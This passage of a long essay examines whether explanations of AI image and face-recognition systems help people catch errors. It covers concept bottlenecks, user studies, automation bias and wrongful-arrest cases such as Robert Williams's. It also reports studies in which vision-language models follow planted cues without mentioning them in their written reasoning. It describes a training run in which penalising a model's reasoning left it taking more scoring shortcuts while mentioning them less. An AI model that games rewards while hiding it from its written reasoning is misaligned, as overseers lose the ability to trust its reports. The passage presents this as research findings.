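|---|---|---|---|
| Long tube on the roof | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Row of side windows | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| Four or more axles | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Fixed starting value | | | −1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.4 |

The formula that converts raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 turns 2.4 into 0.92. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the analyst gets an alert for a missile launcher. But the analyst sees in the video that the "tubes" are rolled-up carpets on the roof of a bus, and changes the tube score from 0.9 to 0. The total falls to −1.2 and the final score to 0.23, so the alert disappears.

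This works because the picture can influence the label only through the attributes. The analyst still can't see why the network gave the tube 0.9, but checking a roof for a tube is easier than judging an unexplained "launcher, 92%". If the analyst had not changed the score and a strike had followed, a tribunal could have asked the analyst why.

Koh and colleagues tested two tasks. One was to name the species of a bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten attributes that radiologists look for. They trained the bottleneck models in three ways:

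- Independent: the label model learns from the true attributes.
- Sequential: the label model learns from the attribute network's actual scores.
- Joint: both parts learn together, and training minimises the label error plus λ times the attribute errors.

| Model | Birds misidentified | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
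| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

Rudin's stricter rule would therefore require a bottleneck model for the knees but not for the birds. The attributes may explain the difference, since radiologists use those same ten to assign the grade. Attributes that identify a face are harder to list. Koh and colleagues recount that researchers had built a face recogniser around named attributes by 2009, but that ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than such early models.

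When the researchers simulated a person correcting attributes, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. A hospital or a military would get this benefit only if its staff had time to make corrections and were usually right.

### When an attribute carries hidden information

An attribute score can also carry information about something other than the attribute it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose most launchers in the training images stood on snow. Joint training might then produce a tube score of 0.9 for a tube on snow and 0.7 for a tube on sand. The analyst would read both as "there is a tube", but the label model would use the difference as evidence of snow. An analyst who saw a tube on sand and raised its score from 0.7 to 0.9 would unknowingly give the label model evidence of snow.

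Independent training prevents the label model from learning such a code, because it is trained only on the true attributes. On birds, independent training gave an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training, though some of the joint model's advantage may have come from leakage.

Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the collection had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged, even in a photograph that hid its wings. A network could therefore get "black wings" right by recognising a crow. The attribute scores were wrong only about 3% of the time, but that doesn't show that the network used the wings to judge their colour.

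*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to reduce leakage with a penalty that limits how much information the attribute scores can carry. On the same bird collection, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected one group of attributes after another, and the models beat every other bottleneck design the researchers tested. If the label model had relied on hidden codes, some corrections would probably have made the answers worse. But the steady rise is weaker evidence against hidden codes if all birds of a species share the same attributes, because each correction then also gives the label model information about the species.

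A bottleneck can be an improvement where people can see the attributes for themselves and agree on which ones decide the label, as may be the case for some vehicles. It would help the bus driver less, because other men also have heavy eyebrows and a square jaw.

### Do written reasons mention what mattered?

Newer models take a picture and a question, then answer in words, often after writing out their reasoning. The driver's matcher might write that both men have heavy eyebrows and a square jaw and are therefore probably the same person. The driver could understand such an explanation immediately, and so could an officer using one of the language-model interfaces that now come with some targeting software.

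Models that explain themselves in words have no bottleneck, because they compute each word from the picture, the question and the words written so far. The written reasoning can influence the answer, but the picture and the question can also influence it directly, in ways the text doesn't show.

Researchers plant misleading cues to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colours of polygons. They took 50 questions that it had answered correctly and added marks to the images that pointed to a wrong answer. The model then chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning didn't mention the marks. It might, for instance, report that a purple polygon was red, as though the image showed that colour.

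When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose that answer 49 times, but its reasoning left out both cues only 6 times. Judged only by how often its reasoning mentioned a cue, the model would seem to have improved, although it was wrong more often. In 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the reasoning mentioned the written hint but not the marks on the image.

In a related test with 40 questions, the researchers told the model to list its visual evidence and any cues before answering. Unmentioned cues fell from 6 to 0, but wrong answers stayed at 39.

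The commercial models tested gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. It followed none in 48 questions about recoloured photographs. On polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 questions and mentioned one every time. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

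*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) also examines biases that models already had, because planted cues are artificial. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is more common among women, and some models judged hair colour less accurately for blond men and for women who weren't blond. None of these models gave gender as a reason, though many mentioned it in passing. When the task was to tell water birds from land birds, the models often did give the background as a reason.

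The researchers suspect that models are more likely to mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. If so, their written reasons will tend to leave out what an affected person most needs to know. For example, if a match depended on the driver's ethnicity, the model would be more likely to mention his jaw, even though the use of his ethnicity would give him strong grounds for complaint.

### Do written reasons cause the answer?

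A model's written reasoning can omit something important and still affect its answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested for this effect in two medical models that answer questions about scans. They took the reasoning a model had written, changed one detail, such as "left" to "right" or "mass" to "no mass", and made the model continue from the altered text. The answer changed to what the altered text implied in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma.

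How the researchers presented the text mattered a lot. When they gave LLaVA-Med the same altered text as outside evidence instead of as its own reasoning, the figure was only 33.3%. Swapping left and right had the least effect on both models' answers, which is worrying because confusing the two could lead to surgery on the wrong side.

Some models also insert pictures into their reasoning, such as a close-up of the relevant area. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that altering these pictures barely changed the answers, while altering the text changed them a lot. It attributes this to training that rewarded models for including pictures whether or not the pictures were correct. A close-up of the driver's eyebrows would look like evidence for the model's answer, but it might have had no effect on that answer.

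These results are compatible with the ones on planted cues. In the polygon experiment, the marks may have led the model to write "red", which may then have led it to the wrong answer. The written reason would be a cause of the answer, but the reader would still not learn what caused the reason.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues found another complication when they tried to correct a misled model on 50 recoloured photographs. When they replaced its reasoning with what it had written before they added the cues, the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 30. When they supplied only its earlier answer, without the reasoning, the number rose to 38. When they kept the earlier reasoning but removed anything that revealed the answer, only 1 was correct. So when an altered text changes a model's answer, the cause may be the conclusion in the text rather than the argument for it.

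### Penalising what a model writes

A developer who finds objectionable reasons in a model's text might train the model not to write them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that acted directly on a model's reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and how often its reasoning mentioned them.

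Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. If the shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

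Regulators could create the same pressure. If they rejected every face matcher whose written reasons mentioned skin colour, a vendor could pass by training its matcher not to mention it, and the matcher might rely on skin colour as much as before.

The driver's expert would therefore have to test a written explanation much as she would test a heat map. If the explanation was that the jaws matched, she could alter the jaw in the driver's photograph and run the comparison again. Influences missing from the explanation are harder to test for, because she has to think of them herself. For example, the officer might have told the model that the driver was already a suspect, which she could discover only if the police gave her the officer's full question.

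## Do explanations help people catch the machine's mistakes?

The driver's expert can test an explanation by altering a photograph and running the matcher again. An officer with many candidate lists to review is more likely to read the explanation and decide. Only experiments with people can show whether the explanation helps that officer reject a wrong face, and few developers of explanation methods run such experiments.

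Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user interview" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

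The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, so the search would have missed some papers that ran one. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users. But the existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

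### Trust, prediction and errors caught

An explanation can make people trust a system more, help them predict what it will do, or help them catch its errors, but an explanation that does one of these may not do the others. People who call a system explainable may only mean that they like it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of user studies whose questionnaires mostly asked about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Answers to those questions don't show whether anyone caught a mistake.

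Even a rise in accuracy can hide a fall in the number of errors caught. Suppose officers review 100 face matches, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right matches accepted | Wrong matches rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |

The officers make ten more correct decisions with explanations, because most of the matches are right and they now accept nearly all of them. But they also accept 18 wrong matches instead of 12. Researchers who reported only accuracy would count this as a success.

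### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured people's judgments of right and wrong predictions separately. They recruited 950 crowdworkers, 50 for each of 19 small studies, and tested Grad-CAM heat maps alongside ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree, three models designed to be readable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of a picture, while ProtoTree, like ProtoPNet, compares parts of the picture with stored examples. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and one prediction with its explanation, then judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

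| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With Grad-CAM, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. In a second task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heat maps therefore helped people pick the right answer when the model had predicted it, but did almost nothing to help them correct the model's mistakes.

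Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

The experiment had no group without explanations, because participants would have learned nothing from a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation. It therefore can't show that the explanations caused people to accept wrong answers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and sorted the stored examples by class, which is not how many of these models work. Participants might have judged better with the full explanations, but Kim and colleagues had simplified them after pilot studies and had found the complete ProtoTree explanation too much for participants to take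 in.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without explanations. They showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map. Others saw the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier's features rated most similar. One group worked with ImageNet's broad range of objects and animals, and another only with dog breeds. These are the average shares of correct answers:

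| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and a map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The map of the most eye-catching object came from a separate program with no access to the classifier. People did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM, so whatever Grad-CAM revealed about the classifier gave them no measurable advantage.

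Similar photographs helped people catch mistakes on ImageNet because they could see when the photographs didn't match the picture being classified. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown as examples had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. With dogs, the three examples often looked nearly identical to the dog being classified, and most participants didn't know the breeds well enough to spot the difference.

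These averages depend on the mix of pictures, a third of which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. The researchers also estimated results for unaltered pictures in their usual proportions. On that measure, people shown similar photographs did best on dogs too, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score. People shown heat maps did worse than the rule. In a smaller test using only ImageNet, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%).

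An officer reviewing a face match already has two photographs to compare. The most useful addition might be photographs of other people who scored nearly as high as the driver, which would show how little the score distinguishes him from them.

### Predicting what the model will do

Heat maps did better in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether people could learn how a model behaves. The 1,150 participants studied pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for new pictures. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so the maps couldn't give away the answers.

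One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of study, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. Some other kinds of heat map helped people predict how a second model sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. But on a third model, which often confused two species of fox, none of the six explanation methods helped significantly.

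Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image a model used but not what it detected there. Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise once a map highlights it, but a highlighted ear doesn't show what about the ear mattered, and both fox species have ears. Across the three tasks, heat maps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes. Faces are closer to the fox case, since nearly every face has eyes, a nose and a mouth in the same places.

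A map's faithfulness did not predict whether it would help participants. Some of the maps that did best in deletion tests were among the least useful. A developer may therefore improve a method's deletion score without helping the people who have to use it.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often accept an AI's wrong answers because checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

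In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In the largest mazes, which had 50 by 50 cells, people accepted fewer when the route was highlighted. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because participants had to trace them through the maze. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

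The maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see when a route goes through a wall. Red over the driver's eyes can appear whether the match is right or wrong, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. The imaginary launcher detector with named attributes is more like the maze, because an analyst who reads "long tube on the roof" can look at the roof and see that it is carrying carpets.

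A written explanation can be easy to check and still mislead. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes models that correctly pointed out similarities between two faces but wrongly concluded that they belonged to the same person. An officer could confirm, for example, that both men have heavy eyebrows and still not discover that they are different people. To expose a mistake, an explanation has to include a claim that would probably be false if the match were wrong.

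The US military's research agency, DARPA, funded a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to produce models that remained accurate and that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage effectively. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pass on. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help. They also found that the effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. The finding on difficulty agrees with the maze experiments. In HIVE, people also wanted explanations, even though these did little to help them find mistakes.

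### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. An analyst may act on a false alert, or overlook a launcher in plain view because the software didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. In the experiments below, people received advice without being told how the adviser had reached it, so the results measure the habit an explanation would have to overcome.

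In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each picture. Most then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the recommendation as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

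People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after an AI advised them. The chance was highest, at 25%, for people with a moderate background and lowest, at 16%, for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, so it shows how readily people followed the advice, not how often the advice misled them.

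*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked at wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who had done the same task. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the others. These estimates adjust for the cadets' much better performance in practice rounds.

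Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets would have had an AI adviser in about 524 easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516, so it can have excluded almost no rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians treated the two almost the same. This suggests that trained people will use information about a system's test record, which is much easier to provide than an explanation of how the system works. But cadets are students, and experienced analysts at the end of a long shift may behave differently.

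### When the machine has already said "same person"

Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without a machine. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10% to 30% of such comparisons wrong, depending on the test, though a few people are almost perfect. So when police rely on an officer to catch a face matcher's mistakes, the officer may also be wrong, and the machine's answer can influence the officer's judgment.

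In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants first decided whether the two faces belonged to the same person, then saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers told them the system's actual accuracy, which was 92.3%. It got six of the 78 pairs wrong.

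The system's help improved people's accuracy overall, most of all when they had seen the faces only briefly. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, whatever the time limit. Some people who had judged the faces correctly changed their minds, even when they had been asked to commit to an answer first. Their final accuracy was below the system's 92.3% on average, so they would have done better by accepting every decision, though they would have caught none of its six errors.

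The participants were members of the public. Hua and colleagues note that highly trained facial examiners reliably outperform novices, but that other professionals with experience of matching faces can be no better than people who have never done it. The Home Office requires both a trained user and an investigating officer to assess each match. How well this works therefore depends on their training, and also on whether the second person knows what the first one decided.

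In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers who saw the label "same" became more confident that two faces matched. The effect was equally strong whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers said they trusted computers more. Their ability to tell faces apart did not decline, but the label seems to have led them to accept less resemblance as a match. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, this bias was stronger when masks covered part of the faces. People may therefore rely on the machine most when the pictures are poor and they are least able to check its answer.

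### The person who already knows the match is wrong

The bus driver already knows the machine made a mistake, because he was driving his route. He needs to convince someone else, and an experiment that measures how well operators spot errors can't show whether an explanation would help him do that.

*I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) tested explanations on the people whose faces the software was reading. The software watched players' expressions during two computer games and offered hints when they seemed to need them. Players who received explanations understood the software better, trusted it more and did better in the games. They could use what they learned to control when the hints appeared, but a person under arrest can't secure his release by changing his expression.

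Almost no study has tested whether an explanation helps people contest a decision about themselves. Such a study would need participants with a decision to contest, reviewers who could reverse it, and researchers who knew which matches were wrong. The researchers could give some participants only a notice of the match, others the notice and a heat map, and others a record of the threshold, the error rate for similar searches, the other evidence and the officer's checks.

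A test of explanations would measure whether people challenge wrong matches and can name a fault that a reviewer can check. It would also measure how often reviewers reverse wrong matches and how often they reverse right ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 wrongly matched people complain after a bare notice and 40 complain after a notice with a heat map, but reviewers clear 10 in each group. The heat map would have doubled complaints without increasing corrections.

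The researchers should also record how long each correction takes, since the driver may lose his job in the meantime. They should vary whether reviewers see the heat map along with the complaint, because reviewers who see it may be convinced even when the match is wrong. Participants in HIVE were convinced by about two-thirds of the wrong predictions shown with Grad-CAM maps.

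## What can a person misidentified by face recognition find out?

Robert Williams is a real counterpart to the imaginary bus driver. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for stealing watches he had not stolen. Williams sued, and his lawyers questioned under oath the people who had run the face recognition search. From that testimony, we can trace the mistake from the shop's camera to his arrest.

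### From a shop camera to a cell

In October 2018, a man in a St. Louis Cardinals hat stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that represented Williams, said the police apparently did nothing to identify the thief for about five months (Michigan Public, 2020). In March 2019, Detroit police emailed three pictures to the Michigan State Police, who can search driving-licence photographs as well as custody photographs.

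Krystal Howard, a manager at the state police, explained the search in a deposition released by the ACLU (2024). The system sent the picture to the FBI and also ran two algorithms, one from Rank One and one from NEC, on the same database of roughly 50 million photographs. Each of these algorithms returns either 243 candidates or none. The state police had set no minimum score, so the 243rd candidate appears however little he resembles the person in the picture. If the thief had no photograph in the database, all 486 candidates were wrong.

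Williams was ninth on Rank One's list and was not among NEC's 243 candidates. The FBI search returned nothing, which means little because the FBI's database doesn't include Michigan's driving-licence photographs. But Howard believed the state database held several photographs of Williams, and only one of them appeared on Rank One's list.

In another deposition from the ACLU (2024), Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who ran the search, testified that she knew NEC's list did not include Williams. She answered "Nothing" when his lawyer asked what she had done with that information, which no rule required her to act on.

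Coulson chose Williams by comparing faces feature by feature. She said she had "loved the tip of his nose", his facial hair and the thickness of his cheeks, among other things. She usually examines about the first 25 candidates when the picture is clear and up to about 150 when it is poor. The right person may rank lower in that case, but looking further down the list also means she considers more strangers when she is least able to tell them apart.

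A supervisor agreed with her choice. Howard said the supervisor received the report on Williams, but Howard did not believe the supervisor received the full candidate lists.

Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, reviewed what happened next as a paid expert witness for Williams's lawyers. According to his report, *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023), the detective, Donald Bussa, knew that a match alone did not justify an arrest. Bussa wanted a witness to pick Williams out of six photographs, but the employees who had seen the thief did not cooperate, so he showed the photographs to Katherine Johnston, an investigator at a firm working for the store.

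Johnston had not been in the store during the theft. When she compared the six photographs with a still from the security video, she already knew that face recognition had produced a suspect. Her identification therefore repeated the software's comparison, under conditions that encouraged her to agree with it. Bussa's request for an arrest warrant did not clearly state that she had seen the theft only on video.

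Nobody interviewed Williams before his arrest, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. PBS reported that the prosecutor's office later dropped the case and apologised, saying the case should not have been issued based on the police investigation.

### What exposed the mistake

Williams has said he learned about the software only because a detective questioning him remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, he might not have known what to ask for.

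The most damaging facts came out through the lawsuit. The state police had rated the picture "poor". The matching licence photograph had expired, and it had appeared on only one list. The police's only witness had not seen the theft. The police had all of this information before they arrested him, and nobody needed to examine a neural network to find it.

Examining the model's internals might have shown why Rank One ranked Williams ninth. The vendor could have used that explanation to improve its software, but it would not have helped Bussa judge whether he had enough evidence. A list of matching features might even have made things worse. Coulson's comparison was such a list, and every item on it could have been accurate even though Williams was the wrong man.

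The disagreement between the two algorithms was a better warning, and it was available from their outputs alone. It was a good reason to look for other evidence, but it didn't prove a mistake, because NEC's algorithm appears to have been much older and may simply have been worse.

Even with a lawsuit, Williams had to wait for some of the records, and others were reportedly gone. The state police had recorded the picture's quality and the search results in a supplementary report. At Howard's deposition in January 2023, three years after the arrest, Williams's lawyer said he didn't think he had seen the report, although he had issued a subpoena that should have covered it. Bussa said that a prosecutor had approved over the phone the use of Johnston as a witness, but Tarrant reports being told that, according to the police, Bussa's phone logs had been deleted.

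The documents Tarrant reviewed include official reprimands of two other officers. In Tarrant's opinion, the department failed to hold Bussa and his lieutenant accountable. Bussa testified that he still thought he had acted appropriately.

### What Detroit agreed to change

The city paid Williams $300,000, White (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city also agreed to new rules without admitting liability. The rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

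Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match and a witness who picks the same person from a lineup. They also need independent evidence. They may use face recognition only for serious violent crimes and the most serious home break-ins, so under these rules they could not have used it to search for the Shinola thief.

The rules also require a report on each match, which officers must attach to any request for a warrant. It has to include:

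- the picture used for the search, before and after any editing
- anything about the picture that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face
- the date of the matching photograph
- the number of other photographs of the same person in the database, and their dates
- a warning that the result is always false if the suspect has no photograph in the database.

A magistrate receives this report before the arrest, in time to prevent it. If prosecutors bring charges, the police must give them the report too. But the rules don't list the match's rank or score, or the other candidates, among the report's contents. So a magistrate could learn that the picture was poor but not that the suspect came ninth on one list and was missing from another.

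The police also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face matches, using search records going back to February 2017. If they find a case without independent evidence, they must notify the prosecutor, but the agreement does not require them to notify the person they arrested.

### What the defence can demand in New Jersey

Williams got his answers by suing after prosecutors dropped the charges. Someone still facing trial needs them sooner, and New Jersey courts have begun to say what the prosecution must hand over.

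In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. A state intelligence centre searched for his face, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the video to the New York Police Department, where an officer took a different still from it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop workers then picked his photograph out of separate lineups.

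Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search. Prosecutors provided two, including the ten highest-ranked candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to make them provide the rest, reasoning that the software had only supplied a photograph and that the witnesses had identified Arteaga.

The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division disagreed in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The judges reasoned that if the software returns the wrong man, the police build a lineup without the robber, and the witness has no correct person to choose. The software's reliability therefore matters even if prosecutors never mention it at trial. The other candidates matter too, because one of them might be the robber. The judges ordered prosecutors to obtain all thirteen items, including the source code, but still allowed the witnesses' identifications as evidence.

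Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) was pessimistic about what Arteaga had won. A later murder case shows how little a defendant may receive even after a judge orders full disclosure. Police ran a face recognition search on an Instagram photograph, and an officer reported a "positive match" with Tybear Miles. A judge ordered prosecutors to provide the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case, but they produced four pages of search results and a letter from the state police saying it had no record of a search.

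One of the two searches in those pages ranked Miles eighth out of ten. The top five results in the other were all photographs of him. No witness had identified him as the gunman.

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously upheld most of the order in *State v. Tybear Miles* but declined to treat the thirteen items as a fixed checklist. Prosecutors must disclose which tools the police used and how they used them. If prosecutors have good cause to protect the source code or other trade secrets, defendants must show a "particularized need" to get them. The table groups the thirteen items and shows how the ruling affects each group.

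| Information requested | After the Miles ruling | Requires opening the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Prosecutors must disclose it | No |
| Error rates and results in government tests | Must disclose key measures, including public documentation | No |
| The search picture, with any edited versions | Must disclose them | No |
| Matches, ranks, scores and the scale used | Must disclose them; Miles already had some | No |
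| Details of the database | Must disclose information about it | No |
| The analyst's report, name and training | Must disclose them | No |
| Facial measurements used, and their weights | Not listed; if secret, only with a particularized need | Yes |
| Source code | Only with a particularized need | Yes |

The court said basic information of this kind will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. It sent the question of source code back to the trial judge, partly because Miles's lawyer had said he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

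This is a sensible place to draw the line. As Kroll and colleagues pointed out, source code doesn't show the rule that a network learned from its training images. The request for facial measurements could also yield nothing. The Arteaga judges described software that measures the "peaks and valleys" of a face, but a vendor whose matcher is a neural network could truthfully reply that no list of such measurements exists. Error rates and the full list of candidates are more useful to the defence and easier to provide.

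Defendants elsewhere may get much less. Howard testified that when a search in Michigan points to someone the police don't arrest, her unit does nothing to make sure the defence learns of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least eight wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, a figure that can include only the cases somebody found out about.

### When the police don't know either

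A police force can't disclose what its vendor has withheld from it. Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list. He won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*). The judges found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check for racial or gender bias, as the Law Gazette reported.

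Anil Jain, an expert for Bridges, had said that the force couldn't assess whether the training images were biased without information about them. The manufacturer withheld that information, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the software was biased, but it faulted the force for never trying to find out, either directly or through independent checks.

The barrister Goudie (2020) notes in *PSED* that the public sector equality duty concerns how an authority makes a decision, not what it decides. The court still thought the duty important, because a good process leads to better decisions and helps make authorities accountable to the public.

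Access to the training images would not have settled whether the matcher was biased, since a balanced collection can still produce a biased matcher. The force would have learned more from a test like the one the National Physical Laboratory later ran on the custody-photograph matcher. But finding a bias doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it, as the police chiefs showed when they returned to a lower threshold.

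The European Union's courts have given companies' secrets more protection. iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that tested software intended to detect lies from travellers' faces. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked the EU's research agency for documents about the project's legality, ethics and results, and the agency withheld many of them to protect the participants' commercial interests. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency should have released the parts that did not affect those interests, but let it keep the rest secret because the participants already had to publish their results. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

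That approach makes the public wait until a project is over. Anyone who wanted to argue that the EU should not fund lie detectors at all needed the ethical and legal assessments during the research.

### Matches made on the street

Williams was arrested more than a year after the theft. A live match can lead to a stop within minutes, which leaves no time to request documents.

Since 2025, US immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for their faces in government databases. People can't refuse the photograph, and the government may keep it for 15 years, according to an internal document that the news site 404 Media published that year. Someone stopped this way at least knows that a search took place. But if the match is wrong, they need to show it while the officer is deciding whether to detain them, and knowing the software's name or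 average error rate would be little help. A rule requiring officers to check other evidence of identity before detaining anyone would help more.

In Britain, people flagged by live face recognition also learn they were flagged when an officer stops them. Police use of the technology has grown since the Bridges ruling, and in December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for it. The ruling gives a person who is stopped grounds to challenge a force's policy, but no routine way to get the score, threshold or watch-list photograph behind a particular alert.

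### What counts as an explanation in European law

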